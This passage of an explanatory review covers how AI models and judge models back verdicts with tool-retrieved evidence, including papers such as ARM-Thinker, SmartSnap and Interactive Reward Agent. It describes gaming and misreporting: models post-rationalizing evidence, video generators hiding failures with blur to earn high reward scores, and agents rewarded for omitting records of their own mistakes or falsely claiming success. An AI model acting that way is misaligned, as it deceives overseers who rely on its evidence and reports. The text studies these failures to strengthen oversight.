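# Requiring AI models to back their judgments with tool-retrieved evidence that people can check

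## What does it mean for a model to ground a judgment in evidence people can check?

An AI model grounds a judgment in checkable evidence when it presents the judgment with something that a separate program returned and a person can inspect, such as an enlarged piece of an image, a measurement, a document page or a database record. The practice draws on research into language models that cite passages from documents and research into models that examine images with tools. In both cases, evidence can support a claim without having influenced the model's decision, and a reader who sees only the claim and the evidence cannot tell whether it did.

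Suppose a hospital gives a model a chest scan, and the model reports that a lung nodule, a small round growth, measures 9 mm. The report includes a crop, an enlarged region of the scan, with a ruler laid across the nodule. A radiologist can check whether the ruler reads 9 mm. The crop is an advantage over a number alone, but how much it helps depends on how it got there.

### Models, tools and retrieved text

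The model here is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how early examples such as Flamingo and LLaVA laid the groundwork for models that answer questions about a picture, read the print in it or interpret a table. A model can miss small details when it processes a whole image, and *Learning Where to Look* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting models crop and zoom.

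The model produces only text, so it relies on other software to cut up an image or measure something. Developers train it to write requests in a fixed format that the software can detect. Yao and colleagues describe two formats. One uses a separate marker for each kind of action, and the other uses one general marker around a short structured record that names the tool and its inputs. For the nodule, the record might name a measuring tool and give two points on the scan. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues writing. The request is called a tool call, and the result is called a tool output. The stored record of calls, outputs and citations that accompanies a judgment is its evidence trail.

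In older systems, a developer set the sequence of steps in advance. In newer ones, the model chooses each action based on what it has seen so far, including whether to crop, where to crop, and when to stop. This makes the systems more flexible, and also means the model selects its own evidence.

When the evidence is text, the usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A plain language model maps a question x to an answer y, so that y = f(x), using only what it learned in training. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how RAG adds to this input. A search component finds relevant passages z, and the model answers from both the question and the passages, so that y = f(x, z). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) presented a general recipe for training such models and listed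 the provenance of a model's decisions among the open problems. Retrieval alone does not solve that problem, because the model still has what it learned in training and the formula does not show how much of y came from z.

### How training rewards an answer

Developers teach tool use partly by having the model imitate good examples and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It gives attempt i the weight (R<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation, where R<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those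 of the group's rewards.

The reward can come from a simple rule, such as a comparison with an answer key, or from a judge model, which scores or compares the outputs of other models. A judge model whose scores are used in training is called a reward model. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser. People saw two answers to the same question, each with its references, and said which was better. The reward model was trained on about 16,000 of these comparisons to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a single score, scaled so that people would prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Some judge models, such as ARM-Thinker, can call tools before they give a score.

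An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores intermediate steps, such as a single tool call. Yao and colleagues consider outcome rewards simple to build and efficient to scale. Process rewards give finer guidance, but they require more resources, and a model can still learn to produce steps that score well without being good. The choice matters for evidence because, under a pure outcome reward, a model that guesses 9 mm and attaches any crop gets the same reward as a model that measured 9 mm.

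### Five properties of the nodule crop

Authenticity means that the evidence is what the tool returned, neither invented nor altered. Suppose the model never called the measuring tool but typed "9 mm" in the format of a tool output, and the display drew a ruler to match. The ruler is forged even if the nodule is 9 mm across and the model based its whole report on the number it typed. A program can catch this by comparing what the reader sees with the log of what the tools returned, which probably makes authenticity the easiest of the five properties to enforce.

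Evidence supports a claim if, read on its own, it shows that the claim is true or likely. Suppose a model claims that a nodule measures 9 mm and cites an image crop with a ruler that reads 9 mm. If the ruler also spans a blood vessel next to the nodule, the crop does not support the claim, even though the tool returned the crop and the model used it.

An answer can be fully supported by its evidence and still be false. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a quotation. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters accepted the answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers both plausible and supported,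 but only 22.2% of the same answers both truthful and informative. The requirement to quote is part of the problem, because the system may find no web page that denies that Red Bull makes wings grow, and then it has no quotation to support the true answer.

Reliance means that the decision depends on the evidence, so changing the evidence would change the decision. Suppose the patient's file also contains last month's report, which gives 9 mm, and the model copies that figure before requesting the crop. The ruler in the crop happens to show 9 mm too, but the model would have written 9 mm even if the ruler had shown 6 mm. This is post-rationalization, which means reaching an answer by other means and then attaching evidence that fits it. The radiologist cannot tell, because the sentence and the crop look the same as they would if the model had measured.

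Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, using the capital of Germany as an example. A model may cite a document about Berlin because it found the answer there, or because it already knew the answer and then found a document that agreed. The citation is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes an intervention test, which changes or removes the evidence and measures how the answer changes.

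Whether the model relied on the crop hardly matters for this patient, because the crop supports the claim anyway, but it does matter for the next patient, whose nodule has grown since the last report. Reliance matters most where readers cannot easily judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues have law and medicine in mind, where the documents are complex enough that a simple check of the citation may miss an error.

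Truthful reading means that the model's description of a tool output matches what the output shows. In the most obvious failure, the ruler reads 6 mm and the model reports 9 mm, so the output does not support the claim either. A model can also misdescribe an output while its main claim remains supported. For example, the ruler reads 9 mm and the model takes its figure from the ruler, but the report also describes the edge in the crop as smooth when it is plainly jagged. The size claim is still supported, but a busy reader may accept the false description along with it.

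Coverage means that the evidence shown includes everything that bears on the claim, even evidence against it. Suppose a model shows a crop from one slice of a scan, where a nodule measures 9 mm, but the nodule measures 13 mm on the next slice. The crop can be authentic, and the model can have read it correctly and relied on it, yet a reader who sees only the crop will reasonably conclude that the nodule is 9 mm across. Menick and colleagues give an equivalent example for text, a citation of one study whose results several others could not replicate. Coverage is hard to check because the reader has to look for what the model left out.

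Researchers often use the word "faithfulness" for two of these properties. In some work on RAG, an answer is faithful if the cited document supports it. In research on explaining models, an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output, which is closer to reliance. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and has a causal effect on it. To interpret a high faithfulness score, readers therefore need to know which property the researchers measured.

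### Who writes the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text doesn't prove that the model did what it describes. A model could write that it compared the nodule with the scale bar and arrived at 9 mm without comparing anything. The output of a measuring tool comes from the tool itself. The model can decide where to place the ruler, and it can misreport the result, but it cannot make a working tool return 9 mm for two points that are 6 mm apart.

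*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's actions, meaning its tool calls and outputs, from its written reasoning. A model monitoring the agent can review either or both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports from its tests that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models do (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

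A tool's output can still be text the model wrote, because some tools return whatever the model puts into them. A code interpreter runs programs the model wrote, so a one-line program that prints "9 mm" produces an authentic tool output. Nakano and colleagues worried that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite the page. Their browser prevented this by allowing only searches and clicks on existing links. How strong a tool output is as evidence therefore depends on how much of its content the model could control.

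### Early systems

The first systems trained to show their evidence in this way answered questions in text. WebGPT, from December 2021, used a text-only browser with a few commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting. The quote command stored a passage only if the text was on the page, and after browsing, the model composed its answer from the question and the stored passages. GopherCite, from March 2022, had search results in its input and wrote the claim before the quotation. Menick and colleagues express this order as P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c), where c is the retrieved text. A constraint on the output guaranteed authenticity by permitting only exact quotations; without it, the largest model quoted word for word about 75% of the time. Human raters judged support and found 80% of answers plausible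 and supported on a set of factual questions, and 67% on a set that called for explanations. The GopherCite team did not claim to establish reliance, and wrote that its method makes "no attempt to guarantee" that the quotation describes the reason for the claim. Coverage was also uncertain, as Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encouraged WebGPT to pick references that raters would find convincing, whether or not those references reflected the evidence fairly.

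Image reasoning changed in April 2025 with o3, a model OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. Most vision-language models had treated a picture as a fixed input and reasoned about it only in words (*Walk the Talk*, 2026). o3 could crop, zoom and rotate the picture while reasoning, then use the new image in its next steps. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reports 95.7% accuracy on V*, a visual search test, but acknowledges that the model could make the right tool calls, misread the results and answer wrongly, which is a failure of truthful reading. Other groups soon trained models with similar abilities, including DeepEyes, an early open-source model that learned to zoom through reinforcement learning. How to reward a crop was still a research question in November 2026, when *Learning Where to Look* proposed trying alternative crops where the model is uncertain and rewarding each according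 to the visual evidence it produced.

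## How does a judge model use tools to check an answer?

A judge model that can call tools gathers its own evidence before it gives a verdict. It can open a page of a document, enlarge part of a picture, pull a frame from a video or read a file, and continue until it has enough evidence to decide. The verdict depends on what the tools can access and what the model looks for.

Most judge models have no tools. They read the question and the candidate answers once and write a score, sometimes with a short explanation. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARM-Thinker* that such judges reward fluent but unsupported answers and mark down short answers backed by evidence. Their paper came out in December 2025 and then appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. Their own judge, also called ARM-Thinker, is fairly small, with 7 billion parameters.

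### The loop and the tools

ARM-Thinker works in a loop of thinking, acting and observing. At step i it writes a thought q<sub>i</sub>, makes a tool call t<sub>i</sub> and receives a tool output o<sub>i</sub>. A whole run is a list of these triples:

τ = {(q<sub>0</sub>, t<sub>0</sub>, o<sub>0</sub>), (q<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>1</sub>), …, (q<sub>L</sub>, t<sub>L</sub>, o<sub>L</sub>)}

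The model can make only one tool call per turn, and the loop ends when it writes a verdict instead of another call. If a call fails, the model can try again or go straight to the verdict, so it reaches some verdicts without any tool output.

An indexed memory holds one list of candidate answers, each with a short name, and another of images, including every crop the model has made so far. To zoom in, the model gives the name of an image and four numbers between 0 and 1000 that mark the edges of a region. Each crop also gets a name, so the model can crop it further. The tool sometimes adjusts the request, for example by widening any region that would come out less than 28 pixels across, so the crop in the evidence trail may show more than the model asked for.

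The judge has three families of tools. The first crops and zooms in on images. The second retrieves pages from long documents. One of its tools compares a text query with images of the pages and returns up to five of the closest matches side by side in a single picture. Another fetches a page by its number. The third family consists of 19 small programs that check whether a text follows instructions. They count words or sentences, look for forbidden phrases, or test whether every percentage has the right number of decimal places. Each program returns true or false.

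*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools of judge models by purpose. In evidence collection, a tool retrieves material that the judge still has to interpret, such as a page or a screenshot. In correctness verification, the judge picks out a claim and a program tests it, for example by running code or checking a proof. The survey puts ARM-Thinker under evidence collection, which suits the crops and pages. The 19 checks look more like correctness verification, because a result such as "false" is harder for a judge to misread than a crowded page.

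### The zip code on page 5

Ding and colleagues illustrate the loop with a question about a long document: what is the zip code of the address for sending the attached consumer complaint form? One candidate answer gives 89104 and the other gives 89706. The answers differ only in the zip code, so ARM-Thinker searches the document for it. The tool returns pages 7, 5, 10, 14 and 13. On page 5, the model finds a mailing address in Carson City, Nevada, with the zip code 89706, and it chooses the second answer. The answer key gives the same zip code and the same page.

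Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model ARM-Thinker was built from, judged the same pair without searching. It wrote that a section labeled "Mail to" gave an address on East Sahara Avenue in Las Vegas, with the zip code 89104, and it accepted the first answer. Its explanation is as specific as ARM-Thinker's, so someone who read only the two explanations would have little reason to prefer either. But ARM-Thinker's explanation cites page 5, so anyone can check it there.

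The page supports the verdict. The judge plausibly relied on the page, given the search, but that is harder to establish. An intervention test would change the zip code on page 5 and check whether the verdict changed. The search also returned only five pages of a document that has at least fourteen, so if a page outside those five gave a newer mailing address, the judge would not have seen it.

### What the training rewards

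Like WebGPT's reward model, ARM-Thinker learned from pairs of answers. Most of the datasets Ding and colleagues used for tool tasks had only questions, images and correct answers, so the team had GPT-4o-mini write a related but flawed answer to pair with each correct one. They removed pairs that were too similar, and questions that the starting model answered correctly in all five attempts.

Stronger models then judged the remaining pairs with tools. The team kept only the runs that followed the format, reached the right verdict and called a tool successfully. ARM-Thinker first learned by imitation from about 40,000 general preference examples and about 6,000 examples that covered the three tool families. The paper later describes the model's tool use as emerging from rewards without demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with this imitation stage.

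Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed in two stages. The first rewards the model for trying tools at all:

R<sub>tool</sub> = R<sub>f</sub> + R<sub>try</sub> · 1[tool calls > 0]

R<sub>f</sub> is credit for the correct output format. R<sub>try</sub> is credit for an attempt to use a tool, and the bracket equals 1 if the model made at least one call and 0 otherwise. The verdict plays no part. The second stage adds R<sub>a</sub>, credit for a correct verdict, and R<sub>succ</sub>, extra credit for successful tool use:

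- R<sub>acc</sub> = R<sub>f</sub> + R<sub>try</sub>, if the verdict is wrong and the model called a tool
- R<sub>acc</sub> = R<sub>f</sub> + R<sub>a</sub>, if the verdict is right and no tool call succeeded
- R<sub>acc</sub> = R<sub>f</sub> + R<sub>a</sub> + R<sub>succ</sub>, if the verdict is right and at least one tool call succeeded

The formula for R<sub>succ</sub> requires a correct verdict and a successful tool call. Ding and colleagues describe it as credit for tool use that "directly contributes to a correct prediction", but the formula doesn't test whether the tool output contributed to the verdict.

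Suppose, for illustration, that R<sub>f</sub> is 0.5, R<sub>a</sub> is 1 and R<sub>succ</sub> is 0.5, and that three attempts at the zip code question all choose 89706. The first attempt finds the zip code on page 5. The second guesses, then fetches an irrelevant page. The third guesses and calls no tool. The rewards are 2, 2 and 1.5, which GRPO turns into weights of about +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Training therefore encourages fetching the relevant page and the irrelevant one equally. The reward still favors reading indirectly, because over many questions a model that reads its evidence should be right more often than one that guesses, but this effect is weak on questions the model can already answer. Other training methods score the tool output itself.

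The team compared this two-stage reward with two simpler ones. When rewarded only for accuracy and format, the model made about 0.7 tool calls per question and finished at 77.5% accuracy. A fixed bonus for every attempt that used a tool raised these figures to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. The two-stage reward gave the highest accuracy, and calls leveled off at about 1.12. Ding and colleagues take the leveling off as the key evidence that the model learned to call tools when they are useful. But 1.12 is very close to the 1.15 calls made with the fixed bonus, and a count of calls can't show whether the model used the results the tools returned.

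### How much the tools help

The team built ARMBench-VL, a set of 1,499 questions, to test judges of this kind. Of these, 550 are about small details in images, 460 are about long documents and 489 are about whether a text follows instructions. For some questions, the judge chooses between two or four answers, and for others it gives a verdict on a single answer. A much larger model wrote the wrong answers and matched them to the correct ones in style and length, so that a judge could not use either to pick the right one.

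ARM-Thinker scored 64.6% on this benchmark, against 46.1% for the model it started from. Comparing results with the tools on and off shows where the gain came from. OpenAI reported o3's results on V*, a visual search test.

| Model | ARMBench-VL, tools off | ARMBench-VL, tools on | V*, tools off | V*, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1% | 44.3% | 75.4% | 50.3% |
| ARM-Thinker | 59.2% | 64.6% | 82.2% | 86.4% |

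Without training, tools made the starting model worse, and much worse on V*. After training, ARM-Thinker scored 13.1 points higher than the starting model on ARMBench-VL with its tools switched off, and using the tools added another 5.4 points. Most of the gain therefore came from training that made the model a better judge in general, so an image crop shown next to a correct verdict may not be the reason the verdict is correct.

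The results by task also don't fully match the paper's summary, which puts the largest gains in long documents and fine visual detail. On ARMBench-VL, the largest gain was in instruction following, where the tools return true or false. Scores there rose from 45.4% to 73.8%. Fine detail rose from 51.8% to 67.6%. Document questions, which include the zip code example, rose least, from 41.1% to 52.4%, and GPT-4o scored 58.7% on them. Since each document question asks for either a choice between two answers or a verdict on one, random guessing would probably score near 50%. The method therefore often fails on this kind of question, although it works well in the zip code example.

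Ding and colleagues also write that ARM-Thinker surpasses GPT-4o. This is true on ARMBench-VL, where ARM-Thinker scores 64.6% and GPT-4o scores 63.3%, but GPT-4o has a slightly higher average across the paper's three judging benchmarks, 64.9% to 64.0%.

### Judging videos

A video has too many frames for most judge models to process. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge that compares two AI-generated videos and picks the better one, both overall and on several separate qualities. Each frame uses about 500 tokens, the small units of input a model processes, so the judge starts with eight frames. Other judges don't use the remaining frames, but VR-Thinker can retrieve them, for example when the two videos seem nearly tied.

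To save space, the system deletes each batch of requested frames from the model's input after a set number of steps. The model first writes a short summary of what the frames showed. Later steps depend on this summary, so if the model misreads the frames, the error carries through to the verdict unless the model requests them again. Anyone auditing the verdict needs the original frames as well as the summaries.

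When Wang and colleagues replaced the frames the model requested with random frames from the same video, accuracy clearly fell. At least some verdicts therefore relied on the content of the tool output, although a user can't tell which ones from an average over many videos. The results on long videos also suggest that frame selection matters. On one benchmark, GenAI-Bench, VR-Thinker beat the best judge without frame selection by 1.9 points overall and by 5.0 points on the longest tenth of the videos, where eight frames miss the most.

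VR-Thinker's training also links evidence to the verdict more closely than ARM-Thinker's does. The model gives a provisional answer after each step, and each answer gets an accuracy score r. A bonus pays for the improvements between one answer and the next:

r<sub>cot</sub> = k · [(r<sub>2</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>) + (r<sub>3</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>) + … + (r<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t−1</sub>)] = k · (r<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>)

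The middle terms cancel, so the bonus depends only on the first and last answers. A model that was right before it looked at any extra frames earns no bonus for looking. In principle, the formula also creates an incentive to start with a wrong answer, because an attempt that goes from wrong to correct earns more than one that starts and ends with the same correct answer.

In robotics, a judge may also have to decide what to do when a video does not show enough to judge. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, train models that generate videos of robots carrying out instructions, and found that these models can earn high scores by hiding their failures. In one video, blur and shadow concealed physical defects, and a standard scoring model gave its visual quality 0.79 out of 1.

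Their judge begins by describing 32 frames without seeing the instruction. This makes it harder for the judge to report what the robot was supposed to do as something the robot did. In a separate step, it turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the two and goes back to frames, crops and motion tracks where it is unsure. Fixed rules turn its assessment into a reward, with scores T for the task, P for physical plausibility and V for visual quality:

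R<sub>diag</sub> = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

Under this formula alone, a clear and physically plausible video of a robot failing completely (T = 0, P = 1, V = 1) would still earn 0.30. Li and colleagues therefore add two rules. The reward is zero if the evidence establishes failure or if the video does not show something essential. If a required tool breaks down or the judge does not complete the procedure properly, the case is ineligible, and the system repeats the evaluation or leaves the video out of training. Giving unclear videos a zero removes the incentive to hide things, but it does not mean that the robot failed.

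The rule about failure had a large effect. On 60 clips labeled as failures or as impossible to assess, the judge gave a positive reward to 48 without the rule and to none with it. A second version built on a different model went from 51 to 3. Removing any one inspection tool from the full system had a smaller effect, with the first version wrongly rewarding 5 or 6 clips. These results probably overstate how well the system works, because the labels came from an automatic process and the team had used the same clips during development.

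### Checking files and settings

When an AI agent operates a computer, the screen may not show whether it finished the job. It may have saved a file in the wrong folder, or changed a setting that will not survive a restart. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, built a judge that inspects the computer after the agent has stopped. (SmartSnap takes the opposite route and has the agent collect proof of its own work.) The judge reads the instruction and the first and last screenshots, and writes a list of conditions that should now hold. It then checks each condition with commands, file readers or clicks. A condition counts as met only if the judge finds explicit evidence for it. The reward is the share of conditions met:

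r = (y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub> + … + y<sub>N</sub>) / N

Each y is 1 or 0, and a reward above 0.8 counts as success. If there are five or fewer conditions, one unmet condition results in a verdict of failure.

In one case, an agent had updated a spreadsheet through a command, but the window on the screen still showed the old values. A judge that saw only screenshots called the task a failure. The Interactive Reward Agent opened the file and found the new values. Across 321 recorded tasks, the Interactive Reward Agent was right 86.9% of the time with GPT-5.5 as its model, while GPT-5.5 with only the first and last screenshots was right 78.5% of the time. Both used the same model, so the gain came from the tools and the procedure. The Interactive Reward Agent also used more tokens, with a median of about 15,000 per task compared with about 3,000.

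Most of the remaining errors were rejections of acceptable work. The GPT-5.5 version wrongly failed 34 tasks and wrongly passed 8. One of the rejected tasks asked for an image at the top-left corner of a slide, 4 cm wide and 3 cm high. The judge compared the image in the presentation with the original file and found that it matched and was the right size. But the image's vertical position was −1 cm, slightly above the edge of the slide, so the judge counted that condition as unmet and gave a reward of 0.67. The benchmark's own checking script had accepted the slide.

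In this case, the judge correctly read the offset as −1 cm. Its mistake came earlier, when it set the condition for how exact "top-left corner" had to be. Shi and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to conditions of this kind. In another case, a user asked for an image to be mirrored. The judge passed the task because it found the flip in the program's undo history, but the agent had never saved the result. An evidence trail helps with such errors only if it includes the conditions along with the measurements. For example, a person who sees "offset: −1 cm" next to "required: 0 cm" can object to the requirement.

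### Reading the trace or inspecting the result

A judge can also work from the trace, the record of what the agent wrote, did and saw on its screen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared this with direct inspection on 120 computer tasks that people had also judged. The model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at the screenshots from those steps, requesting more if needed. Direct inspection used ordinary programs to read the state of the application, such as the contents of a cell or a stored preference. Both methods used the same checklist for each task.

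The programs matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the model judge matched it on 95. On single checklist items, the programs agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%. The gap is wider for whole tasks because a task in OpenComputer has about seven checks on average, and one wrong check can change the verdict.

Many of the errors the model judge missed were tiny on the screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells, an error that is obvious in the file but easy to miss in a screenshot. In tasks that used a command line, the important output had often scrolled out of view, so the judge had to infer the result from what the agent appeared to have done. A trace is good evidence of the steps an agent took, but those steps do not always have the intended effect.

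Still, the comparison favors the programs in two ways. Wei and colleagues left out tasks that a program could not check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes. A model judge had also helped to find mistakes in the programs, which were then repaired. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people 85.2% of the time, much closer to the model judge's 79%. The model judge also had no access to the files, so the test can't separate the effect of using a program from the effect of seeing the application's state. The screenshot comparison by Shi and colleagues suggests that access matters a good deal by itself, because the same model improved once it could look.

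Inspecting the result can also miss harmful steps the agent took to reach it. The Interactive Reward Agent has instructions to judge only the final state and ignore everything before it. An agent could read a user's private messages while producing a correct spreadsheet, and only the trace would show that it had done so.

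## How can a system be made to submit proof of its own work?

Developers can make a system submit proof by tying its training reward to the evidence it provides. An agent that has just finished a task is well placed to provide that evidence, because the application is still open and the agent has a record of every step. But the reward also gives it an incentive to leave out its mistakes.

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that operate Android phones and end each task by submitting evidence that they completed it. Software keeps a numbered record of each tool call and its output, which here is the screen that followed. The agent then submits a short message and the numbers of one to three records, which software copies to a judge model, the verifier. The agent never retypes a record, so it can't invent or alter one, but it chooses which ones the verifier sees.

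The last screen is often poor proof of an agent's work, because the agent might fill in a table correctly and then return to the home page. Cai and colleagues therefore encourage agents to take extra steps just to produce evidence. For example, when an agent installs a browser extension, the disappearance of the confirmation box doesn't prove that the installation worked, so the agent can look for the extension's icon in the toolbar and submit a record of it.

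The verifier assumes that anything the records do not show did not happen. This works well for things the task required. If a user asks for an expense with a particular date and the records show only the amount, the agent fails, so it learns to show the date. But the rule favors the agent when it has done something it should not have. If the agent accidentally deleted another expense and does not submit a record of the deletion, the verifier assumes that nothing was deleted.

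### What the agent earns

The reward has four parts:

R = R<sub>validity</sub> + R<sub>complete</sub> + R<sub>format</sub> + R<sub>concise</sub>

- **Validity:** 0.2 if the evidence is relevant to the task, even if it proves failure. A record showing that Wi-Fi is still on is valid evidence for the task "turn off Wi-Fi".
- **Completion:** another 0.8 if the verifier accepts the evidence as proof of success. The verifier judges the same evidence three times and must accept it at least twice.
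- **Format:** −1.0 if the agent's output breaks the required format.
- **Conciseness:** −λ times the amount of evidence, where λ is a small constant.

These rules give the agent no reason to admit failure. The verifier has instructions to fail any agent that reports failure or calls a task impossible. Such an agent earns 0.2 before the conciseness penalty if its evidence is relevant. If it falsely claims success with the same evidence, it earns 0.2 if the verifier catches it and 1.0 if not.

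Cai and colleagues trained four models on 726 tasks and tested them on 138 others from AndroidLab, a benchmark covering nine phone apps. The table gives the share of test tasks completed.

| Model | Prompting only | Imitation, no evidence | Imitation, with evidence | Reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
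| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model that had no training on these tasks. A different judge model scored the whole record of each attempt, so the agents did not just get better at persuading their own verifier.

It is less clear that having to submit evidence caused the improvement. The demonstrations with evidence also came from a new pair of large models, and no agent was trained by reinforcement learning without the evidence requirement. The paper doesn't compare the verifier's verdicts on selected records with its verdicts on full ones, which a user would most want to see.

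### The price of a short trail

Over training, the agents settled on submitting about 1.5 records per task. Short evidence takes less work to check and prevents an agent from overwhelming the verifier with material. However, the Llama model came to submit only its last screen, which often doesn't show how the agent got there.

Under the reward formula, a penalty on length discourages records that do little to raise the chance of acceptance. Suppose the penalty, λ, is 0.04 per record. Acceptance adds 0.8 to the reward, so an extra record increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than 0.04 / 0.8, or 5 percentage points. A screen showing what a setting was before the agent changed it might be useful to a person, but it will rarely raise the chance that much. A record of a mistake lowers the chance of acceptance, so including it would reduce the expected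 reward even if λ were zero.

In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested whether verdicts change when a verifier sees a condensed record of an agent's work instead of the full one. Seven models judged each of 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, using the full record and then condensed versions. The questions included whether a step was correct, whether a run was safe and which of two runs was better. The agent's actions and the correct verdict were the same in every version of a case.

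The records were condensed in three ways. One version merged small operations into one larger action. Another hid a helper agent's work and showed only the request and the result. A third replaced early history with a marker and kept recent steps, including the last tool call and its output. Of the verdicts that were correct on the full record, 31.0% failed when operations were merged, 30.9% when a helper's work was hidden, and 20.3% when early history was missing.

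The verifier can fail by giving a wrong verdict or none, and the proportion of each depends on its instructions. The table shows the rounded results for merged operations.

| Instructions to the verifier | Wrong verdict | No verdict | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| Identify the evidence first, and say whether it is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% | 34.5% |
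| Identify the evidence, then audit the judgment | 9.4% | 39.9% | 49.3% |

Judging directly has the lowest failure rate but the most wrong verdicts. A verifier that declines to judge when it lacks enough evidence is arguably working correctly. SmartSnap's verifier, however, must always answer success or failure. This requirement makes sense during training, when the agent can learn to submit more evidence, but in ordinary use the verifier would report some completed tasks as failures.

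When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the hidden steps, 85.5% of the failed verdicts became correct again, and only 5.2% of the verdicts that had survived condensing went wrong. Some of the failures were probably due only to inconsistent judging. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same condensed record corrected 22.5% to 33.1% of the failures, while restoring the exact steps corrected 73.6% to 82.5%.

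Fixed rules condensed these records, whereas a SmartSnap agent picks records that support its case, so the study measures the effect of missing detail but not of selective presentation. Its results do suggest that submitting a short selection and keeping the full record available to the verifier could reduce the trade-off. Verifiers that could request missing steps failed on 25.0% of the merged records, a lower rate than either group that had to identify evidence but could not request more.

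### Turning quotations into crops

A phone agent can cite its own steps by number, but a model answering a question about a long document usually has to cite coordinates, the numbers that mark a box on a page. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) found that openly available models do this badly. Across six models, the boxes matched at most 8.1% of the paragraphs, tables and figures that the answers required.

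In the alternative method, the model writes its answer and copies out the sentences, table rows or captions that support it. A layout program has already divided every page into blocks, such as paragraphs or tables, with a median of 388 blocks per document. Another program measures how similar each quotation is to the image of each block. It then pairs quotations with blocks to maximize total similarity, using each block at most once. The system returns the matched blocks as cropped images. With this method, the same six models found between 25.9% and 46.9% of the required evidence.

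The team also trained one model, with 8 billion parameters, to choose better quotations. Nobody had to mark where the evidence was. A judge model received the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and the crops, and gave three scores from 0 to 5: a for the correctness of the answer, e<sub>rel</sub> for the relevance of the evidence and e<sub>cov</sub> for its coverage. The reward combines them:

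r = (a / 5) · (e<sub>rel</sub> + e<sub>cov</sub>) / 10

A fully correct answer whose evidence scores 4 for relevance and 2 for coverage receives a reward of 0.6. If the model adds a crop that raises coverage to 5 but lowers relevance to 3, the reward rises to 0.8. If the answer scores 0, the reward is 0 regardless of the evidence.

The judge never sees the quotations. If the system matches a fluent quotation to the wrong block, the judge scores the wrong block. For one question about the colors of markers in a chart, the model wrote a description of the chart as its quotation, and the system returned a heading from the previous page.

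The drawback is that the system can hide a bad quotation. It returns a real block cropped from the document for every quotation, including invented ones. Before training, only 14.9% of the model's quotations exactly matched the text of a single block, although some of the others ran across two blocks or were close paraphrases.

Readers can also learn little from the crop about how the model reached its answer. Liu and colleagues tried searching with the question and the model's finished answer instead of the quotations. This method found 38.4% of the required evidence, compared with 39.9% using quotations. After training, it found slightly more than the quotations did, 52.0% compared with 51.2%. A search program can therefore find a crop to support an answer that already exists, as happens in post-rationalization.

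Training raised the number of citations per answer from 2.1 to 4.6, the opposite of SmartSnap's effect on length, because this reward favors coverage and doesn't penalize extra evidence. The model found 51.3% of the required evidence, up from 39.9%, but the share of its citations that matched marked evidence fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When the team kept only as many citations as the model had made before training, they covered about 31% of the required evidence, less than the original 39.9%. A separate judge model rated the evidence as more relevant after training, so the extra crops were not all padding.

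The coverage score is also narrower than its name suggests, because the judge assesses only whether the crops contain enough to establish the correct answer. It doesn't receive the rest of the document, so it can't detect a page that the model left out because it contained contrary evidence.

### Making weak evidence expensive

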